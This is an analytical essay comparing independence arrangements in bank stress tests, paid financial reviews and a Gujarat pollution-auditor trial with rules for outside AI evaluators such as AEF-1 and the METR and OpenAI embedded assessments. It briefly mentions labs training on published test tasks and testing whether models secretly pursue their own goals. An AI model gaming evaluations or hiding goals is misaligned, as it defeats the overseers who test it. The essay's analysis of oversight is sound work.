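In 2009 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, began testing whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Congress required such tests by law in 2010. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to lead its bank supervision, credits the first test with restoring confidence in the banks and helping them raise capital. In the same statement, he opposes the recent changes to the tests (Barr 2025, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*).

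The Fed writes a scenario for an imaginary recession, with paths for 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices. It feeds the scenario and data on each bank's loans and investments into 21 component models, which estimate the bank's income, losses and capital over the next nine quarters. For most types of loan, the expected loss is the chance of default, times the amount owed, times the share of it the bank would lose.

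Since 2020 the result has helped to set the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's main capital ratio falls from 12 per cent to 9 per cent during the imaginary recession, and its planned dividends for a year equal 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, it must hold a buffer of 3.5 per cent on top of the ordinary minimum. In the 2026 test, 32 banks would have lost nearly $708 billion, and their combined ratio would have fallen from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

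One of the Federal Reserve's written principles is that its stress test projections should be independent of the banks' own. Fed staff develop or select the models, and a separate team of Fed reviewers evaluates them, according to the Fed's *Supervisory Stress Test Framework and Model Methodology*. The large banks also run their own stress tests, but the Fed uses the results of its tests to set their capital buffers.

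This independence requires a lot of data, most of which the banks have to supply. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that a bank may submit up to 17 filings a year, some with details of individual loans. If each of the 32 banks tested in 2026 submitted all 17, the total would be 544. Fed staff check the data and ask for corrections. If data on a portfolio are still too poor to use, the Fed can assume a loss rate near the top of the range for other banks, so a bank has little to gain from sending bad data.

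The Fed also needs enough specialists to maintain 21 models, review them and run the test every year. Barr doubted that the existing staff could also publish everything annually and answer comments before each test. Several banks told GAO that the tests had improved their risk management but took up staff and money.

Building the models in-house did not guarantee their quality. In 2016 GAO found that the Fed had not analysed how its modelling decisions affected the overall results or how uncertain those results were. Such analysis is important under the Fed's own guidance on models.

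### The dispute over secret models

For years the Fed described its models in outline and listed their main variables, but withheld much of the detail. Banks complained that they couldn't predict their capital requirements. If a bank's buffer rose, its managers might not know whether its loans had become riskier or the Fed had changed a model. Some of the 12 banks GAO (2024) interviewed wanted more information and more time to meet new requirements. Fed officials replied that they had to balance openness against the risk of making the test less effective.

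In December 2024 banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve. Hintze (2026) reports that they blamed opaque models for volatile results. They argued that the secrecy broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, agreed with much of the criticism, saying that the programme had lacked "any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

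The complaint has some merit, since the models determine a legal requirement that can cost a bank billions. Waller (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that publication would build confidence in the test's fairness and help the Fed improve its models. The Fed also expected investors to judge banks better if they understood the results.

In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models and asked for comments. It also proposed to publish draft scenarios each year. Six governors voted in favour, and Barr voted against. In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing capital buffers until 2027, saying it wanted to consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). It ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models. Banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020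 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), but the result changed no bank's buffer. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had expected from public comment.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, again with one vote against. Each year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios, and on any material change to the models before using it. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results from 2028. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing total capital. Banks with large trading businesses will be tested against two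 imaginary market crashes, and the larger loss will count.

When the Fed first proposed averaging stress test results over two years, in April 2025, Governor Adriana Kugler voted in favour but warned that averaging would bring outdated information into banks' capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, described how banks could exploit the published models. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 4 per cent on one type of property loan, while a bank's own records suggest 7. The bank can make more of these loans, collect the higher interest and hold a buffer sized for 4 per cent. If other banks do the same, the whole system becomes exposed to a mistake in one model. A bank could also make its balance sheet look safer for the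 test date.

Barr expected the comments to be lopsided too, because banks will object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. The proposed models for credit, market and operational risk were already more lenient overall. In the 2024 or 2025 test, they would have left banks' projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher, worth roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of that. But the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs. Banks would then have a reason to make rosier estimates, as Barr pointed out, and something close to that happened in Germany.

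The Fed has not yet used the published models to set capital requirements, so nobody can measure how much banks will exploit them. According to Barr, the Fed's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. The Fed can't make the published details secret again, but it can still correct a model that banks exploit, although it must now seek public comment before making a material correction.

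Publishing its tests would hurt an AI evaluator more than publishing its model would hurt the Fed, because a bank that knows the model must still change its business to exploit it, while a lab can just train on the test tasks. If the evaluator keeps the tasks private, as AISI does, labs can complain, much as banks do, that they can't see how they are being tested.

### Consultants who also served the industry

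Supervisors in a crisis may have neither the staff to build models nor the reputation to make people believe the results. By early 2011 investors had lost faith in official estimates of Irish banks' losses. The Central Bank of Ireland hired BlackRock Solutions, the advisory arm of the investment company BlackRock, to estimate the losses on four banks' loans. BlackRock also managed funds that invested in bank shares and bonds, so its fund managers could have profited from seeing the results early. BlackRock relied on internal barriers to keep the advisers' information from the fund managers.

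The central bank itself made the final calculation of how much capital each bank needed, using BlackRock's loss estimates and economic scenarios agreed with European institutions and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In March 2011 it published the results for each bank and required the four banks to raise a total of €24 billion.

Spain hired Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks around the world. In June 2012 the government published separate estimates by Oliver Wyman and another consultancy, Roland Berger, of how much capital Spanish banks would need in a severe recession. Oliver Wyman estimated €51 billion to €62 billion, and Roland Berger estimated just under €52 billion. The similar results suggested that each firm's arithmetic was sound, but both had used the same scenarios and largely the same data. That September, Oliver Wyman published a more detailed study of 14 banking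 groups, for which audit firms had checked samples of loan files. It put the need at about €59 billion before mergers and tax effects. The Bank of Spain and the economy ministry oversaw the work with European institutions and the IMF.

Oliver Wyman then helped the European Central Bank (ECB) design and manage its 2014 examination of 130 banks, before the ECB began supervising them. The ECB published the manual for valuing the banks' assets in advance, so other specialists could criticise the method. National supervisors and the firms they hired examined the loans, and ECB staff checked their work for consistency. The ECB found that 25 banks had a combined capital shortfall of about €25 billion at the end of 2013.

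All three exercises found large shortfalls, so the consultants were probably not simply protecting the banks. The figures could still be wrong, because a consultant hired to restore confidence may prefer an estimate that looks tough. Outsiders also had limited means of checking them. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, reported that the ECB had withheld much of the information the auditors needed to assess the ECB's banking supervision.

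### Reviews that the bank pays for

American regulators gave banks a larger role in the Independent Foreclosure Review. In April 2011 the Fed and two other regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies, most of them part of large banks, to find out whether they had wrongly taken people's homes in 2009 and 2010. Each company chose and paid a consultant to examine its files, and the regulators had to approve the choice. Some of the consultants had other business with the companies they were reviewing.

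The reviews were slow and expensive. In January 2013 the regulators replaced most of them with payments to borrowers, whether or not a reviewer had found harm in their case. About 4.4 million borrowers were eventually due a total of about $3.9 billion in cash. By then the consultants had cost roughly $2 billion, about half that amount.

GAO examined the episode in 2013 and found that the regulators' guidance had been too broad and that they had done too little to check whether consultants were applying it consistently, so two borrowers with the same complaint could get different answers from different reviewers. Approving the consultants had not given the regulators control of the method. Paying consultants by the hour may also have made the reviews longer, though the regulators had set them an enormous task. Later that year one of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency,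 issued standards for checking consultants' independence and expertise and for overseeing their work.

A New York case provides more direct evidence of a bank influencing its reviewer. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi had hired the accounting firm PwC to review payments that might have broken American sanctions. In 2014 New York's financial regulator found that PwC had removed a warning from its report at the bank's request. The regulator would have learned from the warning that PwC might have needed a different method because of the bank's practice of stripping information from payment messages. PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year ban from some consulting work in the state.

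Britain also makes the examined company pay but gives the regulator more control. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The company may hire the reviewer, but only one the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the reviewer and charge the company. The regulator defines the questions in both cases.

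When a company hires the reviewer, the contract must allow the reviewer to speak directly to the regulator and hand over drafts and working papers on request. A regulator with those rights could have asked PwC for earlier drafts and seen that the warning had been removed. But these rights help only if the regulator asks, and the reviewer may still hope for other work from the same bank.

A skilled person can reach conclusions that embarrass the company that pays for its work. Promontory, a consultancy that also worked on the American foreclosure reviews, examined how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, at first published only a summary. Parliament's Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018, more than a year after Promontory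 finished it.

AISI's relationship with Irregular most resembles Ireland's with BlackRock Solutions. In both cases the public body chose a specialist with interests in the industry and did the final measurement itself. But the Irish central bank had a say in the scenarios, while the British government let the firm propose what to test. The EU's code of practice, which lets labs choose their evaluators, is closer to the foreclosure review. If the AI Office could approve or appoint those evaluators, as British bank supervisors can with consultants, it would have more control while the labs kept paying.

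## An Indian trial that changed who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, a state in western India, polluting factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, much as American mortgage companies chose and paid the consultants who reviewed their foreclosures. In 2009 the state's regulator and four economists changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants and left it in place for the rest. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Jiang and colleagues' study of credit ratings or Behn and colleagues' study of German banks, which had to rely on changes that were not randomised.

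### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie helped fund the experiment that changed who pays the auditor.) The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

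An auditor visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, and the board could disqualify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The plant, which paid for the audits, then chose the replacement, as companies do under the EU's rotation rule for credit raters.

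*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements. A board official told the Harvard Kennedy School (2016) that staff had a "gut feeling" about some auditors but "no proof".

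### The new system

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and the plant had to accept it, as bond issuers would have had to accept a rater under Senator Franken's proposal. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The money came from a pool the researchers had raised for the study, so the trial did not test a pool funded by the industry.

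Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges could not audit this class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they checked. Auditors knew how likely a check was, but not where it would happen.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by comparing each auditor's readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

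Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The signs of false reporting were strongest in the readings for particles in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit (112.5 to 150 milligrams).

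| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

A cluster of readings just below a limit doesn't prove fraud by itself. Pollution controls cost money, so a plant may run them just hard enough to comply. The government may also have chosen a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. But in either case the plants' real emissions would cluster just below the limit, and the back-checkers found no such cluster. At plants under the old system, 59 per cent of the back-checkers' readings were over the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors'.

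The back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors had nothing to gain by making a clean plant look dirtier, so they had probably not measured these plants properly and had written down a legal figure that was unlikely to attract attention.

Temporary cleanups probably don't explain why auditors reported less pollution than unannounced back-checks found. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could have cleaned up for the day, and even an honest auditor would then have found less pollution. But auditors arranged their visits in the same way under the new system, where their readings were much closer to the back-checks. Cleaning up for a day also wouldn't explain why auditors missed the very low readings.

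### More honest reports and less pollution

Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings at plants under the old system were within the legal limit. Auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. If they never reported a legal reading as a violation, they hid about two-thirds of the violations.

Under the new system the gap shrank by 23 points, which means false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. By the same calculation, auditors were still hiding about one violation in seven.

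The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Comparing audit reports with the back-checks showed a within-firm difference in the same direction, but it was less certain because there were far fewer readings.

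About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system were also polluting less. Their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

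The size of the average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They probably did so because of the regulator's penalties. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the actions it took were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the pollution they revealed. AISI has no comparable penalties,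 so a more accurate test of a model might not change what the lab does.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. They warned that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Their sample was too small to test each one separately, and they also doubted that some of them would work alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still win business by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would be tempted to skip it.

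Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

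Some separate evidence suggests that back-checks improve accuracy. After a college had back-checked one of an audit firm's plants under the old system, the firm's reports on plants in that system became more accurate, even though the plants still chose and paid the firm. The firm had presumably realised that someone might check its work there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they had not chosen all of the back-checked plants at random.

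Paying auditors for accuracy also seems to have helped. When it began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system relative to the others. But the researchers had also just shown each auditor how its first-year readings compared with the back-checks, and they reassigned auditors to plants that year. Either could explain some of the rise.

### What carries over to AI tests

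Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures, which neither had designed. If two readings of the same chimney differed widely, either the emissions had changed or someone had made a mistake or lied. An AI tooling supplier, however, designs the test. If Irregular wrote a hacking task with a faulty grader, a second examiner who reran it would get the same wrong score. A Gujarat-style back-check would reveal that someone had misreported a run, but not that the task was badly designed. Back-checks would be more useful for human baselines, where a second firm could time different experts on a sample of the same tasks.

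AISI already chooses and pays its suppliers, so the remaining worry is that they also earn money from labs. The Gujarat results are mildly reassuring, because firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly on their assigned plants while still earning money from other plants that hired them directly. But those firms also faced back-checks, and the plants paying them were not the ones they had been assigned to audit, whereas Irregular's customers include labs that AISI tests.

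Random assignment also needs a pool of firms that can do the same job. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. AISI, by contrast, built its advanced hacking tasks with two firms. Random assignment would work better for the outside evaluators that labs hire under the EU's code of practice than for AISI's task builders, if enough qualified firms existed.

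### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree to the changes, and they took effect only in 2015. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that a long, expensive trial was needed to show that plants should not pick their own auditors, since some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building projects. But the blogger accepted that the trial had given the reform the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

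Random assignment has lasted best. Software picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and the board ordered random assignment again for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). Plants pay a fixed fee, though it is unclear whether the money goes through a common pool.

By 2019 the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff and money or the influence of existing auditors. The board had also not approved paying auditors for accuracy. The two missing measures were the ones that tied an auditor's prospects most directly to the accuracy of its readings.

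India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the scheme's reports, covering 2017 to 2019. The CAG's *Other important issues* says that air pollution figures in the reports did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors, where plants had them. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing estimates. The CAG did not give the size or direction of the mismatches, and they could reflect ordinary variation between visits. There seems to have been no later comparison as careful as the trial's, so it isn't known whether auditors' reports remained accurate.

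Three of the economists and a colleague later studied emissions trading in Surat, one of the trial's two cities, where devices in factory chimneys send live readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that plants in the trading scheme cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with plants outside it. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from trading, not from replacing auditors with monitors.

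### How far the reform spread

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the Gujarat scheme but adopted none. Neither state had a system of outside auditors or a court order requiring one. India's national planning body endorsed the reform, and the US EPA cited the trial in its guidance to regulators.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and to have no other financial ties to the companies they audit. But they let a company hire its own auditor, without explaining how that fits with random assignment, and leave fees to later guidelines. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, though the rules set no minimum rate of on-site back-checks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring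 efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid.

In March 2026 the government gave the agency's role to a body under its commerce and industry ministry, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

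## Independence rules for private AI evaluators

Private AI evaluators have written many of their own rules, whereas in Gujarat a court and a regulator decided who could audit a factory. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

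### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside test of an AI model. Under section 2.2, the lab whose model is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the lab holds in the evaluator. AEF-1 also has a checklist of questions, which the evaluator can answer and publish with its results, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". A "yes" discloses a conflict but doesn't seem to disqualify the evaluator.

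The Forum went further in an open letter in September 2026, after the heads of several labs had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) gives AEF-1 as one example of the terms it wants labs to adopt. It covers five matters:

- **Control and payment.** Labs should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings.
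- **Range of evaluators.** Labs should take in several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see the same systems and data as the senior employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' sensitive data. They should also be able to speak to staff alone and to the lab's board.
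- **Publication.** The lab may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Retaliation.** The lab should not punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator should have funding that would survive such a dispute.

The letter's ban on other significant business is stricter than section 2.2. A firm that a lab does not control may still fail the letter's condition if it sells that lab a large amount of security work.

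### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's own members have close ties to the industry they evaluate. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and some former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public would not trust a similar arrangement among oil companies, whatever the individuals' intentions.

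People involved in the Forum then pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Five days later he published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), about the gaps he found in AEF-1.

The clearest gap is in the question about employment, which covers only people who work for a lab at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the lab last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

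- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

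The first example is less damaging to METR than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR correctly answered a badly drafted question, then disclosed the relevant facts that the question didn't cover. Another evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them. Cunningham's case is better evidence that evaluators can complete the checklist without reporting relevant facts, though his move was public.

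AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers all three cases, but it lets the evaluator decide what counts as a potential conflict. A specific question about the past four years would remove that discretion. METR's conflict policy has a useful test for doubtful cases. Staff write down every detail of the conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. However, the evaluator's own staff still have to guess what that person would think.

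Section 2.2 also has a gap. It covers only control by the lab under test, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small shareholder may have none. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

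To illustrate the other gaps, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical AI company founded by a brother and sister with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a much better-paid job. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if he is too critical. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

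Family ties and donors would be fairly easy to add to the checklist. Many journals already ask authors about both. Family ties have already caused trouble, as in Curi's report on the investigator whose spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. It is less clear which way a donor's interests would push an evaluator. A donor with shares in a lab may want good results, but one who gives out of fear of AI may expect to hear that the danger is real.

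The hope of future access is a harder conflict to deal with. Every evaluator that a lab invites has it, so disclosing it would tell readers little about any particular one. The Forum's letter asks for protection from lawsuits and loss of funding, but a lab can punish an evaluator more quietly by not inviting it again. That threat would be weaker if someone other than the lab chose the evaluator, as in Gujarat, or if the law gave the evaluator a right to return.

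Neither the Forum nor the evaluators Bak-Coleman named seem to have answered the second post publicly.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses.

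Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received employee-like access. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture would meet the Forum's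 condition on payment only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic.

METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data. METR took no payment, in line with its policy of refusing money from labs, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

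In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR explained that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had negotiated one safeguard, the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, a figure METR itself considers highly uncertain. New York's financial regulator would have learned much sooner about the warning PwC removed from its report if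 PwC had been required to list its client's changes.

METR also published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI takes over much of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. One mild disagreement is limited evidence of independence, but it does show that the terms of their agreement left METR free to contradict Anthropic.

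### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

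Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If a finding appears three months after a model's release, customers already rely on the model and the lab may have replaced it. It is unclear whether an assessor can refuse OpenAI's request, or whether all four assessors may tell readers what the company removed, as METR could at Anthropic.

Because OpenAI uses four assessors, they can compare their conclusions, as the Forum's letter recommends, and OpenAI would attract attention if it dropped the most critical one. METR also now works with two competing labs, so neither lab can end METR's work by withdrawing access. Still, OpenAI chose all four assessors and agreed on what each would examine.

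AI labs could reduce the pressure on evaluators by fixing the length of an engagement in advance. An evaluator whose term ends on a set date, whatever it finds, has less reason to please the lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreements that cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. But with rotation, each new team has to learn the lab's systems from the beginning, and few teams are qualified.

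### AVERI's levels and RUSI's matrix

Two other proposals deal mainly with how much an outsider gets to see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI employees founded, wants AI audits to resemble those in older industries. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a paper by AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, and colleagues at 27 other institutions. The paper sets out eight principles for audits, including independence.

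The paper also grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first is an audit of limited length, and the fourth is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. RockCyber, a security blog, reports that the paper recommends the first level for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. The levels mostly reflect how much non-public information the auditor obtained and how thoroughly the auditor could check it. Readers cannot learn from an audit's level who built the tests or who else paid the builder.

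The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the danger outside testers pose to labs. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, some from labs, and had support from Google. They matched six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its training data, with seven risks, such as theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. They rated the severity of each combination and proposed controls.

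Clear ratings could help evaluators, because a lab could no longer refuse access by citing unspecified security concerns. But the seven risks mainly concern the lab's own property. Two months after the paper came out, the failures in Irregular's test environments showed that a badly run evaluation can also harm outside companies.

One recommended control is to limit how long access lasts. A time limit is sensible for security, but if the lab decides whether to renew access, the limit also strengthens the conflict of interest that Bak-Coleman described. A fixed term with no renewal would avoid this problem.

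### How the law defines independence

Under the EU's code of practice, labs pick their own outside evaluators. The code broadly treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the lab financially, operationally or through its management, and the lab doesn't control their conclusions. The code is voluntary, but labs can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act.

The word "depend" in this definition is hard to apply. A firm that gets 60 per cent of its income from one lab clearly depends on it. A firm that gets 15 per cent from each of four labs might claim to depend on none of them, but a reputation among labs for harsh results would put 60 per cent of its income at risk. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.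 The AI Office's own experts already face specific limits on contracts with AI companies.

American states have begun to license evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 813, a California law of September 2026. An organisation can earn an official designation from a state agency by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Organisations that want to use the title must have the designation by 2028. But developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator, so a lab that dislikes the ones available can choose another firm or none. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

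Illinois took the opposite approach. From 2028, large developers of advanced AI must have a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks. Connecticut will choose up to five evaluators for a pilot scheme, and Virginia is studying whether such a scheme would be useful. The enacted laws that Kalkar and colleagues list come from these four states.

New York is not on that list. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, mainly covers the safety plans large developers must publish and the incidents they must report.

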